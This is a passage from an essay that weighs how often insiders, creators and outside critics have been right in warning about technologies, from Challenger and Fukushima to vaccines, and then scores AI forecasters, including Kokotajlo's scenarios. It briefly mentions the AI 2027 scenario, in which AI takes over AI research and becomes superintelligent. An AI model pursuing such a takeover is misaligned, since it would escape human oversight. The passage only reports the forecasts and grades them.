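| 1985 | Roger Boisjoly: the space shuttle's seals could fail and kill the crew | Serving insider | Cause, forecast | Right |
| 1986 | Eric Drexler: self-replicating machines could escape control | Creator of the idea | Forecast | Nobody has built one |
| 1989 | Paul Brodeur: power lines cause cancer | Outside critic | Cause | Largely wrong |
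| 1993 | Peter de Jager: computers will fail in the year 2000 | Serving insider | Forecast | Few failures, after heavy spending |
| 1998 | Andrew Wakefield: the MMR vaccine may cause autism | Outside critic | Cause | Wrong |
| 2009 | Yukinobu Okamura: a huge tsunami could hit the Fukushima nuclear plant | Outside critic | Forecast | Right |
| 2021 | Robert Malone: mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are dangerous | Creator of an early technique | Cause | Wrong |

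### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger seals

Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The boosters were built in sections, with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints. In his *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985), dated 31 July, he told the company's vice-president of engineering that on a recent flight one seal in a nozzle joint had never worked and the gas had eroded its backup. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between sections, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and he expected a failure to cost lives.

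On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster joints. Managers overruled them. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

People inside NASA knew about the danger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that since December 1982 the agency had classed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In his memo, Boisjoly told managers how urgent the problem had become.

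The argument about cold weather went badly for him partly because of how people used the data. They compared only the flights on which seals had suffered heat damage. There had been seven, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. Investigators later added the flights without damage:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
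|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Thiokol's engineers expected Challenger's joints to be around 30°F at launch, far colder than on any earlier flight. Every previous cold launch had damaged the joint seals, compared with 15% of warm ones. In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used the pre-launch data to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at that temperature. Outsiders could have made the same estimate if they'd had access to the flight data.

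Boisjoly gave his memo to the investigating commission. According to Letters of Note's *the result would be a catastrophe* (2009), angry colleagues then shunned him until he left the company. He won an award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988. He was still an insider when he gave the warning, and the public heard it only after the accident.

### The General Electric engineers and Fukushima

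Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric in February 1976 to campaign for a California referendum restricting new nuclear plants. TIME reported that nobody doubted their sincerity but that their press conference offered no new arguments. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group devoted to human relationships and reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its discussions might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. Voters rejected the referendum by about two to one.

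Bridenbaugh, who had headed an industry group that reviewed containment safety, was most specifically concerned about GE's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor overheats. The Mark I is relatively small and relies on a ring-shaped pool of water to condense escaping steam. He recalled in ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) that the designers had ignored the sudden forces a loss of coolant would create, which could tear the containment apart.

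The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whether the three men and a fourth engineer, who had quit the commission, had raised anything the advisers did not already know. A transcript of the committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976) records a GE manager saying that the industry's critics had not come up with "a single new issue". The committee's *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (1976), written 18 days later, describes most of the issues as familiar but lists six that were new to its members. The commission's staff had already considered four of the six and decided they were not problems, so they had never mentioned them to the committee.

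Two of the six were outdated training simulators and the lack of standard control rooms. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, investigators blamed poor operator training and a confusing control room, among other things. GE had not built the reactor, and the engineers had not predicted the accident, but they had been worrying about the right kind of problem.

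GE's manager took the lack of new issues as evidence that the licensing system was working. But the containment problem was real and still unsolved, though the industry had begun work on it before the resignations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Containment System Modifications, Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (1976) describes one plant's changes, which included tying down the ring-shaped pool, and urges the industry to proceed with larger tests. Bridenbaugh's warning told regulators little that was new, but most Californians were probably hearing about the problem for the first time.

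In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* credited the three engineers with foreseeing the trouble 35 years earlier, but that gives them too much credit. The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami flooded the plant's generators, batteries and switchgear. Without power, operators could not cool three of the reactors, and their cores melted. Pressure in the first reactor's containment reached 0.84 megapascals, almost twice its design value of 0.43, about 12 hours after the earthquake. In the other two, pressure peaked after roughly two and three days.

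The containments at Fukushima failed after many hours of heat and rising pressure. Bridenbaugh had resigned over a different danger, the violent forces in the first moments after a pipe breaks. He told ABC News that he believed later modifications had dealt with those forces at Fukushima, but he still thought the Mark I was "a little more susceptible" to losing containment than other designs.

The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) supported his broader point. It required better vents on Mark I plants and on the similar Mark II, partly because these containments were relatively likely to fail once a core had melted. Minor's resignation letter went much further, saying that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered "the future of all life on this planet", but nothing that happened at Fukushima supports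 that claim about reactors.

Other people's warnings came closer to what went wrong at Fukushima. In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a Japanese government research institute, told an official panel that a giant tsunami had struck that coast in 869 and that the plant's safety review should take it into account. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites a 1990 study by Greene, who had worked out that burning hydrogen could break open a reactor building like those wrecked by hydrogen explosions in the accident. Anticipating the whole accident required both geology and reactor engineering, but the geological warning was the most important part.

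### Creators who were more worried than they needed to be

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had invented a basic method for making it in 1973. The group feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment.

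Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to these experiments since. That alone doesn't make the warning a false alarm, because the precautions might have prevented an outbreak. But in 1979 government researchers tested one of the fears directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The US government relaxed its rules around the same time, and laboratories went on to do vastly more of this work with no sign of the feared harm.

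Calling Berg and his colleagues wrong would still be a little harsh. They had written that the experiments might be dangerous and that nobody knew whether they were, which was true in 1974. In hindsight they were probably overcautious, but a delay of some months was worth accepting to find out.

Eric Drexler's warning was more speculative. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He calculated what would happen if one such machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and each copy did the same. Ten hours is 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so the number of machines would be:

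$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

In a scenario called "grey goo", self-replicating molecular machines would outweigh the Earth within two days if they did not run out of materials. The idea spread well beyond engineering. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in a widely read magazine essay in 2000.

The arithmetic is correct, but no one has built the kind of machine Drexler imagined, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was physically impossible. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that factories on this scale would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so nobody would have a good reason to build such machines. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term. Although he had invented the idea, he had no working device to observe, so an outside chemist who knew how atoms stick together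 had at least as much relevant evidence.

Peter de Jager's warning is harder to judge. In 1993 the Canadian programmer told readers of *Computerworld* that old software would fail when 1999 became 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. De Jager was right that the fault existed, as programmers who repaired it could see, but it is less certain that neglecting it would have caused a disaster. Some countries that reportedly did much less also had no serious trouble, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But they may have benefited from software that American companies had already fixed.

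### Robert Malone and mRNA vaccines

Robert Malone calls himself the inventor of mRNA vaccines. These vaccines contain messenger RNA, which cells use as instructions for making a piece of a virus so that the immune system can learn to recognise it. According to Science Feedback's *The development of mRNA vaccines was a collaborative effort*, Malone and two colleagues got mRNA into human, rodent, frog and fruit fly cells in the late 1980s by packing it in tiny fatty particles. He then worked with a team that injected RNA and DNA directly into mouse muscle, and the muscle produced the protein they encoded.

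This was important work, but calling Malone "the inventor" overstates it. Scientists had used fatty particles to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells by 1978, as Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA* explains. Malone's version used positively charged particles, which stick better to the negatively charged RNA, and Nature's *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) credits the biochemist Philip Felgner with developing those. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman later found how to modify mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2023. They have at least as good a claim as Malone to have created the vaccines, and both support the vaccines.

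In 2021 Malone began telling large podcast audiences that the COVID-19 vaccines were dangerous, partly because, he said, the viral protein they produce was toxic to cells. If the vaccines were killing many people, national health records should show it. *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults* (Semenzato, Le Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared 22.7 million vaccinated French people aged 18 to 59 with 5.9 million unvaccinated ones. Over a median of 45 months, vaccinated people were no more likely to die overall and 74% less likely to die from severe COVID-19.

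People who choose vaccination tend to be healthier anyway, so this comparison is poor evidence that the vaccines prevent deaths from other causes. It could also hide a very small harm, but a large one would be hard to miss among so many people.

The vaccines do have a rare, serious side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle, which is most common in teenage boys and young men. In the United States, doctors reported about one case for every 10,000 second doses given to boys aged 16 and 17. Routine safety monitoring established this, and people who warned in general terms that the vaccines were toxic deserve little credit for predicting it.

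Malone's early experiments gave him no special access to the evidence on safety. He had not run the trials of the COVID-19 vaccines, and knowing how to get RNA into a cell is little help in judging how often vaccinated people fall ill. His claims about safety are a clear case of what Ballantyne calls trespassing, which was easy to miss because his experiments and the vaccines both used RNA.

The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., nevertheless appointed Malone in 2025 to the committee that recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and he became its vice-chair. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the committee's members had been improperly appointed. BioWorld's *After judge's injunction, will ACIP disband?* (2026) reports that the judge also suggested Malone lacked vaccine-related experience. His supposed invention of vaccines would show experience in laboratory chemistry,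 which is different from experience in vaccine safety. He resigned on 24 March, complaining to The New York Times of unpaid work, leaks and sabotage, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026).

Regulators' advisers have continued to support mRNA vaccines. In June 2026, all nine members of a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration backed an mRNA flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*).

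### Outside critics who were right, and two who were not

Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, got his evidence on asbestos from a trade union. Its records let him trace 632 insulation workers who had joined the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when general death rates implied 6.6 such deaths:

$$\frac{45}{6.6} \approx 6.8$$

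Manufacturers could have published something similar much earlier. In 1949 a doctor at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, advised against telling workers with early signs of lung damage what their X-rays showed. Anyone who took the silence of company doctors as reassurance was badly misled.

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had neither patients nor company files. In 1974 they asked where chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, went after people released them. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

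$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2 \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina forecast a gradual worldwide loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, which neither chemist had predicted. The cause was chlorine from CFCs, as they had said, but reactions on ice clouds made the damage much worse there.

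Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the cuts will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Unlike the fear of escaped bacteria, this warning is easy to defend even though people acted on it, because scientists measured both the chlorine and the ozone loss before the cuts took effect.

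Paul Brodeur, a staff writer at The New Yorker, wrote about asbestos in 1968 and about CFCs in 1975, and was right both times. In 1989 he warned in the magazine and in his book *Currents of Death* that the magnetic fields around power lines cause cancer. His main scientific evidence began with a 1979 Denver study in which Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper compared the homes of 344 children who had died of cancer with those of other children. More of the dead children had lived near wires that looked able to carry a high current. But the researchers did not measure the fields inside the homes, and when they classified the wiring, they knew which homes were those of the children who had died.

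Later studies with better measurements found little or nothing at ordinary levels of exposure. A 2000 analysis by Anders Ahlbom and colleagues, which pooled nine studies, did find about twice the usual rate of leukaemia among children exposed to the strongest fields. Only 0.8% of children had that much exposure. Even if the fields were the cause, which remains unproven, the share of childhood leukaemia they would account for is:

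$$\frac{0.008 \times (2 - 1)}{1 + 0.008 \times (2 - 1)} \approx 0.8\%$$

Brodeur's record shows a problem with judging journalists and campaigners by their past successes. He reported Selikoff's research on asbestos and Rowland and Molina's on ozone, but the research he reported on power lines was much weaker. A reader in 1989 would have done better to examine the Denver study than to count how often Brodeur had been right.

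Andrew Wakefield, a doctor in London, had no such record. In a 1998 paper, he and colleagues described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems. In eight cases, the child's parents or doctor linked the onset of these problems to the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). He then called publicly for separate vaccines. He did not work for a vaccine maker, but lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers were paying him. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010 after a medical tribunal found that he had acted dishonestly. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Anders Hviid and colleagues found that those who had received the vaccine were slightly less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not, a difference that chance could explain.

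### Why the table cannot give a rate

The outside critics in the table did better than the insiders and creators, but this means almost nothing because the result depends on which cases were chosen. Replacing Drexler and Malone with two engineers who correctly warned that bridges would collapse would reverse it, and the new list would be no less fair.

Warnings become famous because of how they turn out. People remember Boisjoly's memo because Challenger exploded. Engineers who wrote equally urgent memos about parts that never failed are forgotten, and we don't know how many such memos there were.

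Suppose that insiders give 1,000 warnings, of which 100 prove right. Writers later retell half of the right ones but only 2% of the wrong ones, leaving 50 right and 18 wrong warnings in print. A reader who counts them will think that insiders are right 74% of the time, not 10%. Now suppose that outside critics are also right 10% of the time, but that writers retell only 0.5% of their wrong warnings because they find a stranger's mistakes less interesting. The same count would suggest that outside critics are right 92% of the time, although the two groups differ only in how often writers retell their mistakes.

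The people debating Challenger's launch made the same kind of mistake by looking only at flights with damaged seals. They could have corrected it by adding the other 17 flights, but nobody has a comparable list of all the warnings about technology.

Individual cases can still show how a warning went right or wrong. Fukushima, for example, shows that reactor engineers may know a lot about steel but very little about tsunamis, though individual cases can't show how often that happens.

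### Attempts at a fairer sample

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a history of hazards such as asbestos, examining whether governments could have acted sooner. The agency's 2013 sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings*, explains that the first volume drew its lessons from a selection of such cases. Critics of precaution could reasonably ask about the warnings that had proved wrong.

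Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to answer them in a chapter of the sequel, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each one. They accepted only four as cases where a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist:

- a swine flu epidemic that American officials feared in 1976, which never came, though the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against it;
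- the artificial sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not happen in people;
- food irradiation, as a danger to consumers;
- southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease that American officials expected to return after a bad year in 1970.

Hansen and Tickner accepted 4 of 88 accusations of false alarm, or about 5%. This is not the share of all warnings that are false, because the 88 accusations were not a sample of warnings. The figure leaves out any groundless warning that nobody listed as a false alarm.

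Their definition also keeps the number down, because they counted a case only if a government had acted on the warning. This excludes alarms that everyone sensibly ignored, which are among the most important mistakes to count when judging how reliable warnings are. They reasonably set other cases aside because scientists had not settled the question, but an unsettled case is not evidence that the warner was right.

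The European Environment Agency was not a neutral judge, either. Its *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, portrays opponents of precaution as vested interests worried about short-term costs and as scientists too attached to conventional thinking. The review would have been more convincing if two teams with opposing views had classified the same 88 cases separately and then published where they disagreed. Still, Hansen and Tickner showed that many of the stock examples of false alarms are poor ones.

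The first half of *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines seven people who foresaw a disaster, including Okamura, who warned about Fukushima. Clarke had himself been an insider whose warning went unheeded when, as White House counterterrorism adviser, he pressed for action against al-Qaeda before September 2001. He and Eddy noticed that the people they studied tended to be proven experts who reasoned from data and spoke up early about something that had never happened before.

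All seven had been right, so the book cannot show whether these traits distinguish them from people who were wrong. Plenty of mistaken experts are also data-driven, early and ignored. One of the seven, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, had warned about Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis. She had the same traits in December 2010, when she wrongly predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, amounting to hundreds of billions of dollars, within about a year.

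The second half of the book is a better test, because Clarke and Eddy chose its seven warnings before knowing the outcomes. The warnings were about AI, pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, attacks on machines connected to the internet, asteroids and gene editing. The gene-editing warning came from Jennifer Doudna, who had helped to invent the method, while Laurie Garrett, who warned about pandemics, is a journalist. COVID-19 arrived three years after the book was published. Most of the other warnings have no date by which they could be judged wrong, and seven warnings are too few to estimate how often such warnings prove right.

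### How often workplace reports check out

Records of workplace complaints avoid much of the selection problem, because someone logs every report when it arrives, before anyone knows whether it is true. In 2023 data from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of employers, the median employer substantiated 45% of the reports it investigated. Employers substantiated named reports more often than anonymous ones, perhaps because investigators could question the people who made them.

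Employees who report misconduct inside a company seem to be right a little under half the time, by their employers' own count. The true share may be higher, because employers have a reason to clear themselves. Most of the reports are about problems like harassment, discrimination and misuse of expenses, and very few are about the safety of a new technology.

Lawsuits under the US False Claims Act involve more serious accusations. Anyone with evidence that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Most of these whistleblowers are current or former employees. The Justice Department investigates each claim and has usually joined no more than a quarter of the suits. The suits it joins nearly always end in a payment, while most of the others recover nothing. This suggests that well under half of the accusations succeed.

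Success in court is a rough measure of whether a claim was true. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial, and the department turns down some sound ones because the sums are small or it has too few lawyers. The prospect of a reward also attracts people with poor evidence, which would make the success rate lower than it would be among people who gain nothing by speaking.

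Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposes corporate fraud. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, leaving out cases that courts dismissed or that settled for trivial sums. Outsiders exposed most of them, even though the facts were hidden inside the companies. Employees revealed 17%, journalists 13%, and non-financial regulators another 13%. Auditors found 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such frauds, found 7%.

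Employees probably knew about far more frauds than they revealed. Of the named whistleblowers, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

These percentages are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how often an employee's accusation is true. They also leave out undetected frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many there were by studying the clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which all had to hire new auditors after it collapsed in 2002, when many people were looking for fraud. They compared the frauds revealed at those companies with the frauds revealed elsewhere and concluded that only about a third of frauds are normally detected.

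These figures all concern events that had already happened. An investigator who hears that a clinic billed for 400 blood tests it never carried out can request the laboratory's records and have an answer within weeks. Inside access helps far less with forecasts, so the 45% can't be applied to a resigning engineer's prediction about the next ten years. Boisjoly's managers could measure the erosion on a recovered seal, but no records existed in 1986 that could show whether Drexler's machines would consume the Earth.

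## Do the people who build AI forecast it better?

Forecasting tournaments keep a full record of predictions, as hotlines keep a full record of complaints. Tournament organisers set the questions in advance, everyone answers the same ones, and nobody can drop the answers that turn out wrong.

Before such tournaments covered AI, researchers had to use whatever predictions people had published. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were written. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, as well as old predictions whose dates had already passed. That was a good reason to distrust both groups, but it could not show which was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived.

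### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people predict threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were *superforecasters*, generalists chosen for their record of accuracy on short-term questions. The others were experts on the threats, typically from universities, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

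Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then debated them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, who argued again and revised their forecasts. Participants were paid for accuracy, but since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, they could also earn bonuses for explaining themselves persuasively and correctly predicting what other participants would say.

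By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

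But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing experts over superforecasters or the reverse. The median of many people's estimates is therefore a better guide than the opinion of one impressive person, including an insider who has resigned.

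### What each group expected of AI

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
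| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The likelihood ratio shows how much this should raise a listener's trust in the experts' view of AI. On each question, the experts gave between two and four times as much probability to the truth. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

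The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all of them. Someone who was right that those models would improve quickly would have done well on every question. The ratio in the experts' favor is probably closer to 3 than to 65. That is still a real advantage, though a forecaster who gave an 8.6% chance to something that then happened did not expect it.

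The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did but were no more accurate overall, partly because they expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters said $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more progress than generalists do, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

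The tournament also compared subject experts with skilled forecasters, which is different from comparing builders with outsiders. A professor who studied AI policy counted as an expert even if they had never trained a model.

### Accuracy now and fear about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

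Participants' accuracy so far doesn't settle this, because those who did better on short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risk as the rest (the correlations were all close to zero). People who were good at predicting other participants' answers, however, gave lower estimates of risk. That may show good judgement, or only that they had conventional opinions and knew it.

The accuracy scores are an imperfect test of who is right about AI because they also cover energy and weapons. Even a test limited to AI might not help much. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the announcement. If two people expect the same things until 2030 and disagree about what follows, events before then can't show which of them is right.

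People's estimates of extinction risk may also be unstable. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this, though, and even a factor a thousand times smaller would change their estimates a thousandfold.

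### A researcher who helped write the tests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, helped create the AI benchmarks MATH and MMLU. In 2021 he commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on them. The best system could then solve about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt wrote that the 2025 forecast surprised him because he had expected the problems to stay hard for longer.

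In June 2022 a Google model solved 50% of the test's problems, about three years earlier than the generalists had forecast. Steinhardt, who knew the test better than almost anyone, had expected even slower progress.

He then published his own forecasts for the following year. When he scored them in 2023, he ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then the forecasters he had hired. He was scoring his own forecasts on very few questions, but the tournament's later results also placed the experts ahead of the superforecasters. He may have improved less because he knew how language models work than because he had just been badly wrong about them.

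### Company staff, academics and chief executives

A newer project does separate people who work in the AI industry from people who study it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began monthly surveys in June 2025 and will run until 2028. Its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy and 60 superforecasters.

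The comparison published so far covers what these groups expect, not how accurate they have been. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each relevant question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results give little support to the popular idea that people in the industry are more excited about AI than economists are. They also suggest that the groups' accuracy scores will be similar, because similar forecasts get similar scores.

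But only 20 of the 76 industry members work for one of five leading AI companies. That is too few to show whether they foresee anything that others miss, and the panel has no separate category for people who have quit.

The heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. Chief executives have more inside information than anyone, but they are raising money, which may give them a reason to predict fast progress.

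*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes several that were far too bold, so the tournament doesn't show that the boldest forecast is always the best. One person expected a score of 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 37.2%. Confident predictions spread well online, so the collection probably contains more of them than a fair sample would.

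### Daniel Kokotajlo's record

Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, has published forecasts detailed enough to score. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario describing each year from 2022 to 2026. A reviewer whom commenters call Jonny graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
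|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Getting 19 of 35 right is impressive for a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT and offered as one way things might go. His estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024 was close, for example, but he was wrong that the hype would begin to fade that year.

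Jonny spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who now works with Kokotajlo. Jonny had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of Kokotajlo's collaborators, praises the scenario but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the things that did not happen.

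Kokotajlo wrote all this before he joined OpenAI in 2022. His best-known success is therefore evidence that he forecasts well, but not that working at an AI company makes people better forecasters.

After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted. People who grade themselves are tempted to be generous, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions, and their main result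 counted against their forecast.

Kokotajlo has since moved his dates closer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

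What changed their minds most was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. That implies that AI has made progress faster by a factor of about:

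$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's model. He had overestimated progress in 2025, and although his forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, he underestimated this speed-up.

METR's figures are also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The public version also omits METR's detailed evidence that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Readers have to trust METR on this, much as they have to trust a defector about a private meeting. But METR's staff saw the data without joining Anthropic or resigning from it, and Kokotajlo learned more from their visit than he could have from his two years at a different company.

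Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, has a shorter record. That year he predicted that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by a forum author, judges three of his eight major predictions on track, one (that open-source models would fade) clearly wrong, and the other four open or too early to grade.

### Why forecasting ability is easier than forecasting harm

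Nearly everything that anyone has scored so far concerns what AI can do or how quickly it is improving. Defectors mostly warn about what it will do to people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows how different the two tasks can be. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe, made forecasts for the end of that year:

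| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
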